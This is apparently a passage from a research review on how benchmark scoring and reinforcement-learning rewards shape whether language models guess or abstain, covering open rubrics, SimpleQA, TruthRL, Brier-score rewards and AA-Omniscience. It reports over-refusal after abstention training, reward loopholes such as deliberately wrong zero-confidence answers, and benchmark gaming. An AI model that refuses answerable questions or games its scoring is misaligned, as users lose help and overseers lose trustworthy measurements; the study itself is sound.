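With an open rubric, the check raised every model's score at every penalty, including a penalty of zero. Kalai and colleagues conclude that open rubrics consistently encourage developers to adopt the check, while closed-rubric accuracy discourages them from doing so.

At a penalty of 1, the check helped three of the models less under the open rubric than under the closed one. Grok 4 gained 0.04 instead of 0.19, because stating the penalty had already raised its score without the check from 0.02 to 0.22. Stating the penalty also raised GPT-5's score without the check, from 0.05 to 0.18. These models could evidently make some use of the rule by themselves.

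The result at zero penalty is the one an ordinary error penalty could not have produced, and it depends on the change of procedure. If the system had still abstained whenever its two answers conflicted, accuracy would have fallen again. Picking the better answer instead raised accuracy by one or two percentage points. The comparison at zero penalty is therefore between giving one answer and giving the better of two, without admitting uncertainty in either case.

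The change of procedure is defensible, since a system that can read the scoring rule can choose the procedure that suits it. A system that sees only the question lacks this information, but developers know that a leaderboard ranks models by accuracy even when the questions don't mention it. They could run the answer-picking version on that leaderboard and give users the version that abstains. With the open rubric, the system makes this adjustment during the test, so developers can use the same system for the leaderboard and for users.

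With the closed rubric, Claude Opus 4.5 declined to answer about a third of the questions and had an accuracy of 0.37. The instruction never to abstain raised its accuracy to 0.46 but barely changed that of the other three models. Its accuracy gap with GPT-5 shrank from 12 points to 4, so most of the original gap came from its greater caution, not from a lack of knowledge.

### Scores below zero

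At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models without the check scored below zero under the open rubric, so they would have done better to answer every question with "I don't know". *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) reprints these scores, which appear in the open-rubric columns below. The closed-rubric columns are calculated from the error rates above, so they are approximate.

| Model | Closed, penalty 3 | Closed with the check, penalty 3 | Open, penalty 3 | Closed, penalty 9 | Closed with the check, penalty 9 | Open, penalty 9 |
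|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | −0.1 | 0.3 | −0.05 | −1.8 | −0.2 | −1.50 |
| GPT-5 | −0.8 | 0.0 | −0.31 | −3.5 | −0.8 | −1.34 |
| Grok 4 | −0.9 | −0.1 | −0.17 | −3.7 | −1.0 | −1.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −0.5 | −0.3 | −0.20 | −2.3 | −1.5 | −1.01 |

Stating the penalty helped every model, but not nearly enough. GPT-5's score of −1.34 at a penalty of 9 means it answered between 15% and 23% of the questions wrongly, down from 44% with the closed rubric. But at most 77% of the answers it gave were right, though it was supposed to answer only when it was more than 90% confident.

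For Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4, checking two answers without mentioning a penalty also worked better than mentioning the penalty without the check. Only Claude Opus 4.5 did better with the stated penalty. For most of these models, disagreement between their answers was a usable sign of uncertainty, but stating the penalty alone did not lead them to use it.

Kalai and colleagues describe the negative scores as strong overconfidence. Overconfidence could cause them, but a model could also score below zero if it judged its chances accurately and failed to apply the threshold. Moon points out that a negative score alone doesn't show whether a model lacked knowledge or decided badly when to answer.

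Gemini 3 Pro's result at a penalty of 3 is also too close to zero to count as strong overconfidence. About 3% of SimpleQA's questions, or roughly 130, are faulty. At this penalty, changing one answer from wrong to right adds 4 points to the total. If the grader had marked good answers wrong on 54 of the faulty questions, correcting those marks would bring Gemini's score up to zero. At a penalty of 9, even correcting the marks on all the faulty questions would not bring any of the scores up to zero.

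### GPT-5-mini and o4-mini

Kalai and colleagues also compared two smaller OpenAI models, GPT-5-mini and the older o4-mini, without the check. Here the open rubric changed which model ranked first.

| Share of questions | GPT-5-mini, closed | o4-mini, closed | GPT-5-mini, open, no penalty | o4-mini, open, no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 16.0% | 20.6% | 21.8% | 20.2% |
| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% | 76.7% | 79.3% |
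| Abstained | 63.2% | 2.6% | 1.5% | 0.4% |

In closed-rubric accuracy, o4-mini scores 4.6 points higher than GPT-5-mini, although it gives nearly four times as many wrong answers. With the instruction to always guess, GPT-5-mini leads by 1.6 points. Both differences are statistically significant. Kalai and colleagues gave earlier figures in OpenAI's plain-language account, which show the same pattern but a smaller accuracy gap, with 22% for the newer model and 24% for o4-mini.

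GPT-5-mini abstained mainly on questions it was likely to get wrong. When instructed to guess, it answered about 62 more questions in every 100 and got about 6 more right. Assuming that its other answers stayed much the same, only about 9% of these additional answers were right, compared with 43% of the answers it gave when it could choose whether to answer.

The comparison is good evidence against using closed-rubric accuracy to measure knowledge. It is weaker evidence that open rubrics reward caution, because at zero penalty GPT-5-mini guessed almost as freely as o4-mini and was wrong almost as often. A model that knew the same facts and guessed by default would have scored just as well. Caution is an advantage only when the test penalizes wrong answers. With a penalty of 1, GPT-5-mini would have been far ahead of o4-mini even under the closed rubric, scoring −0.05 against −0.56.

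Some testers already give models this kind of instruction. Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* describes a cleaned-up version of the benchmark, made by Google, with a more accurate answer key and fewer near-duplicates. In its prompt, Epoch AI calls the exercise a guessing game and tells the model that wrong answers carry no penalty. The prompt is in effect an open rubric with a threshold of zero.

### How far the results reach

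The experiment tests which methods would rank higher under a given score. Kalai and colleagues did not train any models with open rubrics or study whether developers would respond to the new scores. The results therefore don't show whether open rubrics would reduce hallucination in ordinary use.

None of the scores reflects the extra computing the check requires, which is three model calls per question instead of one. A developer might have a better use for that computing than raising accuracy by one or two points. The benefit is larger at higher penalties, but a company with many users might still hesitate to triple its number of calls.

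The whole experiment cost $2,778.56, mostly because the models reasoned at length before answering. *Reproducing the experiments*, the guide to the study's code, lists $949.52 for Grok 4 and $154.40 for Claude Opus 4.5. Claude may have reasoned much less under the default settings, which could also have affected how often it repeated its errors. Kalai and colleagues warn that the experiment was not a controlled comparison of the four models.

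Using only one benchmark is a greater limitation, since the proposal is to add open rubrics to many mainstream tests. On SimpleQA it is fairly easy to tell whether two answers agree, because both are usually a name, a date or a number. On SWE-bench the check could reject good solutions, because two repairs to the same software can look different and both work. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) also leaves open whether a model that gives accurate short answers will write accurate long ones.

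All four developers have since released newer models, so the error rates are out of date. The loss of accuracy applies more generally, because any system that withholds some correct answers will lose accuracy. But the loss shrinks as models learn more of the answers and get better at recognising the ones they don't know.

It is also unclear which OpenAI model the researchers tested. The Nature paper names GPT-5 and gives the identifier "openai/gpt-5", while *Reproducing the experiments* names GPT-5.2, a later model, in both its list of models and its table of costs. The two documents give the same total cost to the cent, so they almost certainly describe the same run, and one of the labels is wrong. The 44% error rate may therefore not be GPT-5's, but this hardly affects the argument, which depends on comparing each model with itself.

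## Training models to decline

Other researchers have varied the reward in reinforcement learning to test whether a model learns to guess when the reward doesn't penalize errors. In this kind of training, a model produces many responses, a grader scores them, and the training procedure makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

### Rewards for correctness alone

Developers train reasoning models largely on problems with known answers, such as competition mathematics. The usual reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, which is binary grading applied to training.

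Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, used this reward to train four open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 mathematics problems. They then tested the models on questions with no answer, such as problems with a key number removed. Every prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. On one set of problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30% of the questions before training and 8% afterwards. Refusal rates fell for all four models on all three test sets, and in nine of the twelve cases the trained model declined at most 2% of the questions.

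Song and colleagues also replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, for which only "I don't know" earned the point. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct then declined 85% of the same test problems, although the smallest model barely improved. Accuracy on answerable mathematics problems mostly fell by 5 percentage points or less. The trained Qwen model also declined 99% of unanswerable factual questions, which Song and colleagues take as a sign that it had learned the limits of its knowledge. But accuracy was tested only in mathematics, and the factual test contained no answerable questions, so a model that declined every factual question would have done just as well.

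Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, found a similar problem in larger models. Their benchmark has over 35,000 questions that a model should not answer outright, such as how much medicine to give a dog of unknown weight. On these questions, two reasoning models, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, abstained 24% less often on average than the ordinary assistants they were built from.

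Both reasoning models had learned from another model's written reasoning, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Tülu 3 provides a better test because its developers released a copy after each stage of post-training. Training on example responses and on preferences improved abstention for most kinds of question. Reinforcement learning for correct answers then reduced abstention in both the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions.

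When Kirichenko and colleagues raised one model's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens, its accuracy improved but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. The reasoning often contained doubts that were missing from the final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones but fail to abstain.

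### Charging for errors

Unlike an unanswerable problem, a question about someone's birthday has an answer, though the model may not know it. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared two rewards for questions of this kind. The binary reward was 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, including an abstention. The three-way reward was 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, which is an error penalty of 1.

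Their training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation, works as follows:

1. The model responds to the same question several times.
2. A grader marks each response, and the mark determines its reward.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation.
4. Training makes responses with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

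If a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, they all get −1 under the binary reward, so the model learns nothing from the group. Under the three-way reward, the abstentions score above the group's average, so they become more likely.

When a group also contains correct answers, an abstention scores above average only if wrong answers outnumber correct ones. For a general penalty L, it scores above average if the share of correct answers among the group's answers is below the threshold t = L/(1 + L). The algorithm therefore measures the model's chance of being right by repeated trials, without relying on the model's stated confidence.

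Wei and colleagues trained two open models on one set of factual questions and tested them on four. These are the average results when the models had no documents to consult:

| Model and reward | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| binary reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| three-way reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, before training | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% |
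| binary reward | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% |
| three-way reward | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% |

The binary reward produced the most accurate version of each model, and it gave at least three times as many wrong answers as the version trained with the three-way reward. This is strong evidence that models hallucinate more when developers optimise them for accuracy, a step in the argument that the study only asserts.

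The binary reward can also reduce errors. When Llama could consult documents, its error rate fell from 54.1% to 47.7% under the binary reward, because it learned to find more of the answers. The rate fell to 18.8% under the three-way reward.

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) reports the same difference between rewards in an earlier experiment on a larger model, Qwen3-14B, scored at thresholds t of 0.6 and 0.8. A correct answer earned 1 − t, a wrong answer lost t and an abstention earned 0. On trivia questions, the version trained with this scoring rule averaged 0.034 and the version trained with a binary reward averaged −0.133. On NQ-Open, a set of questions that people had typed into Google, they scored −0.037 and −0.347, respectively.

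#### How large the penalty should be

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, varied the penalty. They added an instruction permitting "I don't know" to each problem and used rewards of 1, 0 and −L, with a further deduction for badly formatted responses. Each penalty produced a separate model. The results for Qwen3.5-4B on difficult mathematics problems were roughly:

| Penalty in training (L) | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
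|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | almost none |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.3% | 6.2% |
| 10 | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% |

A penalty of 1 avoided about five errors for every correct answer lost. Raising it to 10 avoided another 3.5 errors per 100 problems but lost about 25 more correct answers. The increase is worthwhile only for someone who considers an error at least seven times as bad as a correct answer is good.

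Changing the reward for abstaining has a similar effect. Wei and colleagues tried rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5, which correspond to thresholds of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. As the reward rose, Llama's error rate on their main test, with documents to consult, fell from 26.9% to 19.4% to 15.8%, and its accuracy fell from 57.7% to 56.6% to 50.5%.

Wei and colleagues recommend a reward of 0 for declining because it gave the largest gap between correct and wrong answers. But that gap is the score when each wrong answer carries a penalty of 1, so the best training reward was the one that matched the test. At a penalty of 3, the model trained with a reward of 0.5 would have scored highest.

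### Rewarding honest confidence

Instead of abstaining, a model can give an answer along with its confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to do this. Let q be the stated confidence, and let c be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The reward is

c − (q − c)²

The squared term is the Brier score, which dates from a 1950 paper on weather forecasting. A correct answer with 100% confidence scores 1, a wrong answer with 100% confidence scores -1, and a wrong answer with 0% confidence scores 0.

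If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)²

The term (q − p)² lowers the expected reward unless the stated confidence q equals the true probability p, so the model does best to state p. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% earns 0.36 on average and stating 100% earns 0.20. When q equals p, the expected reward is p², so the model also does best to give the answer most likely to be right.

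The reward needs both parts because, with the Brier score alone, a model could score perfectly by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence. Replacing the Brier score with the common logarithmic score could also favor deliberately wrong answers. An honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would then earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would earn 0.

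This reward is closely related to the open rubric. If the model answers whenever its stated confidence is above the threshold t, and an abstention earns t, then its average score over all thresholds from 0 to 1 is qc + (1 − q²)/2. Doubling this and subtracting 1 gives the reward that Damani and colleagues used, so their method in effect trains for every threshold at once.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that require several facts, after removing some of the paragraphs that contained those facts. They also tested it on six other sets of questions. The table gives calibration error in percentage points.

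| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy on other tests | Calibration error on other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 53 | 53.3% | 40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 37 | 53.9% | 46 |
| Correctness and Brier score | 62.1% | 3 | 56.2% | 21 |

Using the Brier score as the reward greatly improved calibration with almost no loss of accuracy. It did not reduce errors on the main test, where 37.9% of answers were wrong, compared with 37.0% for the correctness reward. The model still answers every question because the expected reward is p², where p is the probability that the answer is correct, and this is above zero even for a blind guess. Asked for a birthday it doesn't know, such a model would give a date and add that it is almost certainly wrong.

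To prevent the error, someone has to apply a threshold to the stated confidence. On mathematics problems, Mohamadi and colleagues compared their models, which were trained to abstain, with a version of this method that applied a threshold. The two did equally well when errors carried no penalty, but the models trained to abstain did better at every penalty above zero. The stated confidence was also less reliable on unfamiliar questions, where a gap of 21 points remained. Damani and colleagues found that their model could still give high confidence to several contradictory answers.

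### Telling models the penalty

A model trained with a penalty of 10 will tend to stay cautious even on questions where guessing is encouraged. To do well on open rubrics, a single model has to adjust its caution to the penalty in the prompt. In most independent tests, models have hardly adjusted.

Mohamadi and colleagues told 11 leading models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, that they would lose between 1 and 100 points for a wrong answer. On school mathematics, medical and science questions, the models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and were wrong more than 10% of the time. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, got similar results from ten models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash. Explicitly telling the models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

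Wang and colleagues then decided for the models whether to answer, by applying the correct threshold to each model's stated confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam, this raised all ten scores at penalties of 10 or more. But every score was still below zero, so the models would have done better to abstain on every question. Their average stated confidence ranged from 51% to 94% on questions that they mostly got wrong. The models were therefore overconfident, in addition to not using their stated confidence to decide when to answer.

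These results seem to conflict with the study's own experiment, in which four models abstained more as the threshold rose. GPT-4o did the same in tests by Kumaran and colleagues. The wording of the prompts may explain part of the difference, because the study's prompt gives the probability below which the model should abstain, while a model given only a penalty has to work out that probability. But Kalai and colleagues got similar results in a small trial that stated penalties, so differences between the models and questions probably matter too.

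Moon used the study's wording to separate the effect of the threshold from the effect of mentioning abstention. The main test covered 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 0.75, the models abstained on 20% of questions. When Moon added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'", they abstained on 91%. However, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the abstention rate by less than one percentage point with that line and lowered it slightly without it.

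The 91% alone does not show that the models were following the rule. To test whether they could apply a threshold, Moon told them the probability that a proposed answer was correct and asked whether to give it. The small models barely took the threshold into account. Two models with 14 billion parameters did much better, but changing the threshold still had little effect on how often they abstained when they answered questions themselves.

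### Training on stated thresholds

The obvious remedy is to state a different threshold in each training example and calculate the reward from it. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an attempt that used the preprint's prompt and drew thresholds at random between 0 and 1. The model made errors less often as training went on, but the threshold in the prompt did not affect its rate of errors or refusals.

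Mohamadi and colleagues had slightly more success. They trained one model on penalties of 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10, and it abstained more when the stated penalty was higher. But its abstention rate differed by only 8 percentage points between the lowest and highest penalties, compared with 34 for the models trained separately. A model trained on the average penalty of 3.6 did slightly better overall. Mohamadi and colleagues suggest the changing penalty acts partly as noise in the reward during training.

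A model could also learn the thresholds used in training without learning the general rule. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B on examples of when to answer at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. At a new threshold of 0.3, it should have answered more questions than at 0.5, but it answered 17% instead of 31%. A version trained on four thresholds did answer fewer questions as the threshold rose, and it scored above zero at the new thresholds of 0.4 and 0.6, though not at 0.75. But when Moon added a request to keep the reply to a few words, the model answered 93% of the questions.

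Terven and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B at thresholds of 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90 and tested it at 0.65 and 0.85. Before training, it answered 79% of trivia questions and its average score was −0.141. After training, it answered 28% and its average score was 0.009, barely better than always abstaining. Raising the threshold from 0.65 to 0.85 reduced the share it answered by only 2 percentage points. The share fell about as much in a control model whose prompts stated different thresholds but whose reward never changed. With three runs of each kind on 504 questions, the experiment was too small to show whether varying the reward helps.

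Terven and colleagues got better results with a separate component. They left the original model unchanged and trained a copy to judge whether the original's answers were correct. The system showed an answer only if this judge's adjusted confidence was above the threshold. Using the judge's confidence instead of the original model's own adjusted confidence raised the share of trivia questions answered from 20% to 31% and lowered the share of those answers that were wrong from 23% to 14.5%. The system can follow any threshold because ordinary software compares it with the judge's confidence.

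These failures may reflect the particular training methods rather than a general limit. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) presents a method that trains a model to adapt its decisions to the stated threshold without an outside rule.

### Excessive refusals and poor transfer

Training a model to decline can make it refuse questions it could have answered. Wei and colleagues tested an older method, R-Tuning, which trains a model on examples that pair "I don't know" with questions beyond its knowledge. They counted a question as beyond Llama's knowledge if all of 256 attempts were wrong. Before this training, which used factual questions, Llama got 83% of a set of school mathematics problems right. Afterwards it got 2.4% right and declined 91.3%. The model trained with the three-way reward got 84.6% right and declined only 2.7%, so teaching a model to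 abstain does not inevitably make it refuse too often.

Large penalties can have the same effect. When Mohamadi and colleagues trained a small model on logic puzzles, a penalty of 20 made it decline every puzzle. With a penalty of 10, it declined 97% of the easier puzzles early in training, but about 10% of them later.

A model that has stopped answering may be unable to recover, because when every response in a group is an abstention, all the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the group. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) develops a theory of this collapse and presents it as a caveat to the error penalties that Kalai and colleagues propose. A model that never abstains can have the opposite problem. When every response in a group is an answer, the penalty for attempting an answer is the same for all of them and cancels out when the algorithm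 subtracts the average. Terven and colleagues note that this could weaken training on thresholds.

Strict graders may also make models too cautious. Terven and colleagues marked an answer correct only if it matched an accepted answer after minor tidying. They reviewed 150 responses and found 40 correct ones that this method had marked wrong. They didn't choose the responses at random, so this doesn't give an overall error rate. But in training, each such mistake penalises the model for a correct answer and pushes it towards abstaining on questions it can answer.

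The evidence on transfer to new subjects is mixed. The three-way reward reduced errors on all of the factual tests, although Wei and colleagues had trained the models on only one. Mohamadi and colleagues found that penalties still worked when they trained on one set of medical questions and tested on another. But the judge that Terven and colleagues trained on trivia did badly on NQ-Open, where 43% of the answers it let through were wrong. Withholding every answer would have scored higher there. Moon had a similar problem when adjusting models' confidence on trivia and then using the adjusted confidence for questions that included many obscure subjects.

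Extending this training to long answers is harder. These experiments reward answers that a grader can mark as right or wrong as a whole, but a biography can be mostly right. *Abstain-R1* (Zhai, Liang and Kang, 2026) went a little further by also rewarding a model for explaining what information an unanswerable question lacks. The 3-billion-parameter model improved at both declining and explaining, and still did well on answerable questions. But the reward checks an explanation of one missing fact, so it does not show how to penalise a single false sentence in an otherwise accurate page.

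## How developers and benchmarks count wrong answers

In OpenAI's September 2025 account, Kalai and colleagues wrote that "all of the primary eval metrics" need to reward expressions of uncertainty. By December 2026, several prominent tests subtracted points for wrong answers or counted them separately from abstentions. Few tests used open rubrics, which tell models how their answers will be scored. The clearest example is Epoch AI's, which tells models that wrong answers carry no penalty.

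### AA-Omniscience

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks AI models, introduced a test in November 2025 that charges for errors. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Each question has a short, exact answer, and models have to answer from memory, without a search engine or other tools. A second model grades each response as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. The score is

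100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

This is an error penalty of 1, so answering raises the expected score when a model is more than 50% sure. Partly correct answers and abstentions both score zero. Anthropic used the same arithmetic for the "net score" in the system card, or safety report, that it published with Claude Opus 4.6. Artificial Analysis now calls its own measure a net score too.

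The original prompt asks a model to say clearly when it doesn't know, and adds that "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". The prompt makes an error worse than an abstention but doesn't specify how much worse, so it is only a partial open rubric. The ranking in OpenAI's Model Spec also leaves this out.

The grading instructions are lenient about hedged answers. In one example, a model responds that it doesn't know who first proposed a philosophical thought experiment, but that it could have been either of two people. The grader should mark this as not attempted, although one of the names is right, whereas on SimpleQA "I'm not sure" followed by a wrong name is an error. But the instructions are strict about precision. A model that gives a software version as "1.5" instead of "1.5.0" loses a point, so some of the errors on this test are incomplete answers rather than inventions.

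When the test came out, a model that declined every question would have scored 0, ahead of all but three of the 36 real models. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a later version could halve the penalty, which would lower the confidence threshold for answering from 50% to 33%. The problem has since become less pressing because the best models now score far above 0.

### Different winners under different scores

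The table shows how much the choice of score matters. The shares of wrong answers are approximate because they are calculated from the published accuracy, hallucination rates and net scores. The first four models took the original test, while the last two took version 1.1, which has different questions. The results for the last two come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partly correct | Net score |
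|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 22% | 0 |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning) | 39% | 49% | 12% | −10 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 33% | 5 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 62% | −6 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (v1.1) | 59% | 5% | 37% | 54 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (v1.1) | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 |

Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small, cheap model, gave fewer than half as many correct answers as GPT-5 but had the higher net score, because it declined most of the questions it couldn't answer. Claude 4.1 Opus came first overall, although Grok 4 and GPT-5 were more accurate.

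The same thing happened a year later with much better models. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on version 1.1, and Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score. Carbon moves ahead once the penalty for an error is a little over half a point. At a penalty of 3, Carbon would score about 45 and Fable 5.1 about 2.

That last comparison is unfair to Fable 5.1, since nobody told it that errors carried a 3-point penalty. With that information, it might have declined many more questions. A closed or half-open rubric can show that Fable 5.1 was less cautious than Carbon in this test, but not which would better follow a stated threshold.

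Scores have risen quickly. Only three of the original 36 models scored above zero, and the best scored 4.8. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis switched to version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions and drops questions that had become too easy. Most models score lower on it, so Carbon's 54 probably understates the improvement.

These rankings predate Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November 2026. Early reactions to GPT-6.2 Astra suggest that a better general score need not mean fewer hallucinations. The Chinese technology outlet 极客公园 reported in *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026) that the model ranked second on Artificial Analysis' general index, but that developers who tried it reported more hallucinations. These reports are impressions from the first day of use rather than measurements.

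### What a hallucination rate measures

Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate, which is easy to misread. It is

incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

The denominator of the hallucination rate excludes every question the model answered correctly. Out of every 100 questions, Fable 5.1 failed to answer 32 correctly, and it gave wrong answers to 22 of those, so its hallucination rate is about 69%, while its error rate across all questions is 22%. A model that knows most of the answers can therefore make few errors and still have a high hallucination rate.

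OpenAI has used the same term for the share of all questions that a model answers wrongly. Its account of the study lists error rates on SimpleQA of 26% for GPT-5-thinking-mini and 75% for o4-mini. By Artificial Analysis' formula, the rates would be 33% and 99%. Both definitions are valid, but a reader who compares the two companies' figures could be badly misled.

A model can have a low rate without knowing much. Claude 4.5 Haiku's rate on the original test was 26%, compared with 81% for GPT-5, which knew far more of the answers. On version 1.1, Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, at 4%. It rarely gave a wrong answer when it couldn't give the correct one, but a user would still need to know how often it answers at all.

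### SimpleQA Verified and the F-score

SimpleQA Verified, Google's cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, has 1,000 questions. Google's main score for it is an F-score, the harmonic mean of two figures: the share of all questions that a model answers correctly, c, and the share of its attempted answers that are correct. If the model attempts a share A of the questions, the second figure is c/A, and the formula simplifies to

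F = 2c / (1 + A)

An extra wrong answer lowers the score because it raises A without raising c, but the penalty is mild. By the formula, an extra answer raises the score on average whenever its chance of being right is above F/2. This threshold is never above 50%, and it is lowest for the weakest models, which have the most questions to guess on.

Inspect Evals' *SimpleQA/SimpleQA Verified*, the documentation for a public implementation of the test, includes results for GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model. It attempted 42.2% of the questions and got 10.8% of all questions right, for an F-score of 15.2. If it had also guessed on every question it declined, and 8% of those guesses had been right, its F-score would have risen slightly, to 15.4, but it would have given about 53 more wrong answers per 100 questions. Its net score (the percentage right minus the percentage wrong) would have fallen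 from −21 to −69.

The questions don't mention the F-score, so the rubric is closed. Inspect Evals at least reports correct answers, errors and abstentions separately, so readers can apply whatever penalty they like.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, runs the same questions but reports only accuracy. Until August 2026 it asked them without further instructions, and Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. Accuracy therefore partly measured how willing each model was to guess.

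On 27 August Epoch AI began adding its instruction to guess. It chose the wording after testing nine versions, and the question without an instruction, on 12 models. For the models it retested, the average share of declined questions fell from 15% to under 1%. Epoch AI also withdrew its scores from tests without the instruction.

Epoch AI credits this open rubric to a recommendation from another organisation, Generality Labs, not to the study. The rubric still has one of the benefits that Kalai and colleagues predicted, because Anthropic no longer loses points on this test for making its models cautious by default. But it covers only the easy half of the proposal, since it doesn't show whether a model would hold back if errors carried a heavy penalty.

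### The main leaderboards

AA-Omniscience has gained some influence, although Kalai and colleagues doubted that separate hallucination tests would have much. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) includes it in the chapter on responsible AI. More importantly, Artificial Analysis counts it towards its Intelligence Index, the general ranking on which GPT-6.2 Astra came second.

Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* assigns AA-Omniscience 15% of the index, with 10% for accuracy and 5% for one minus the hallucination rate. The index does not use the benchmark's net score.

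This mixture discourages guessing more than you might expect from the small weight. With Carbon's results, answering a question instead of declining it would raise the index only if the answer had a better than 58% chance of being right. With Fable 5.1's results, even an answer certain to be correct would add almost nothing to the index. One more correct answer per 100 questions adds a point of accuracy, but it also raises the hallucination rate from 22 out of 32 to 22 out of 31, because the rate's denominator shrinks. The index therefore penalises errors, but the size of the penalty depends on the model's other answers and would be hard to state in a prompt.

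The other eight evaluations in the index mostly follow the pattern the 2025 audit found. HLE-Diamond, a revised selection of 1,000 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, prompts models for their confidence, but the index uses only the share of correct answers. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests practical computer work, a model gets credit for a task only if the result passes every check.

AutomationBench-AA is a partial exception. It gives models office tasks in simulated business software and awards credit for each objective they complete, but a model loses all credit for a task if it breaks a rule about what it must leave alone. In its descriptions of the nine evaluations, Artificial Analysis does not mention telling models how many points they would lose for a wrong answer.

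### What OpenAI reports

OpenAI employed three of the study's four researchers when they did most of the work, so its releases are a natural place to look for the new approach. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of a major model, has about 40 rows of results. One row is for an "internal hallucination benchmark", on which Astra scored 4.2% and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 12.2%. That row has no figures for other companies' models. Most of the other rows are accuracy or success rates.

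Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the page from around the launch and found that Astra's listed hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back within about a day. GPT-5.6 Sol's went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points. That may be true, but noise of that size matters much more for an error rate of 4% than for an accuracy of 90%.

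Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Forlini that the system card gives "barely any details about the evaluation", not even the number of questions. Without an abstention rate, outsiders can't tell whether Astra made fewer errors because it answered more questions correctly or because it declined to answer more often.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes another test, which uses conversations that ChatGPT users had flagged as containing factual errors. OpenAI measures how often the new model makes any error and how often it repeats the error the user flagged. Astra did substantially better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both. OpenAI warns that the error rates are much higher than in normal use because it chose difficult cases.

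This test has advantages over SimpleQA because the questions come from users, the answers can be long, and a single false statement counts. But neither measure gives credit for a correct answer, so a model that declined every question would get a perfect result. In 2025 OpenAI's account of the study presented accuracy, errors and abstentions side by side and explained why all three matter. The Astra card's section on hallucinations has no such breakdown. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the October card for two smaller models, also lists user-flagged conversations as its only hallucination test.

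OpenAI also uses a closed rubric to penalize long answers. On HealthBench Professional, a test of medical answers, it deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, because long answers can score more points without being more useful. OpenAI states that it does not give models the details of this penalty in their prompts. One argument for withholding them is that users don't state a character limit either. Kalai and colleagues likewise acknowledge that closed rubrics in general are closer to ordinary use.

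### The commercial objection

Developers may have a reason other than benchmarks to let their models guess. In September 2025 the academic Wei Xing argued in The Conversation that users prefer confident answers, and that estimating uncertainty takes extra computation. If so, a company that followed the study's advice could lose customers to one that didn't, even if every leaderboard changed its scoring.

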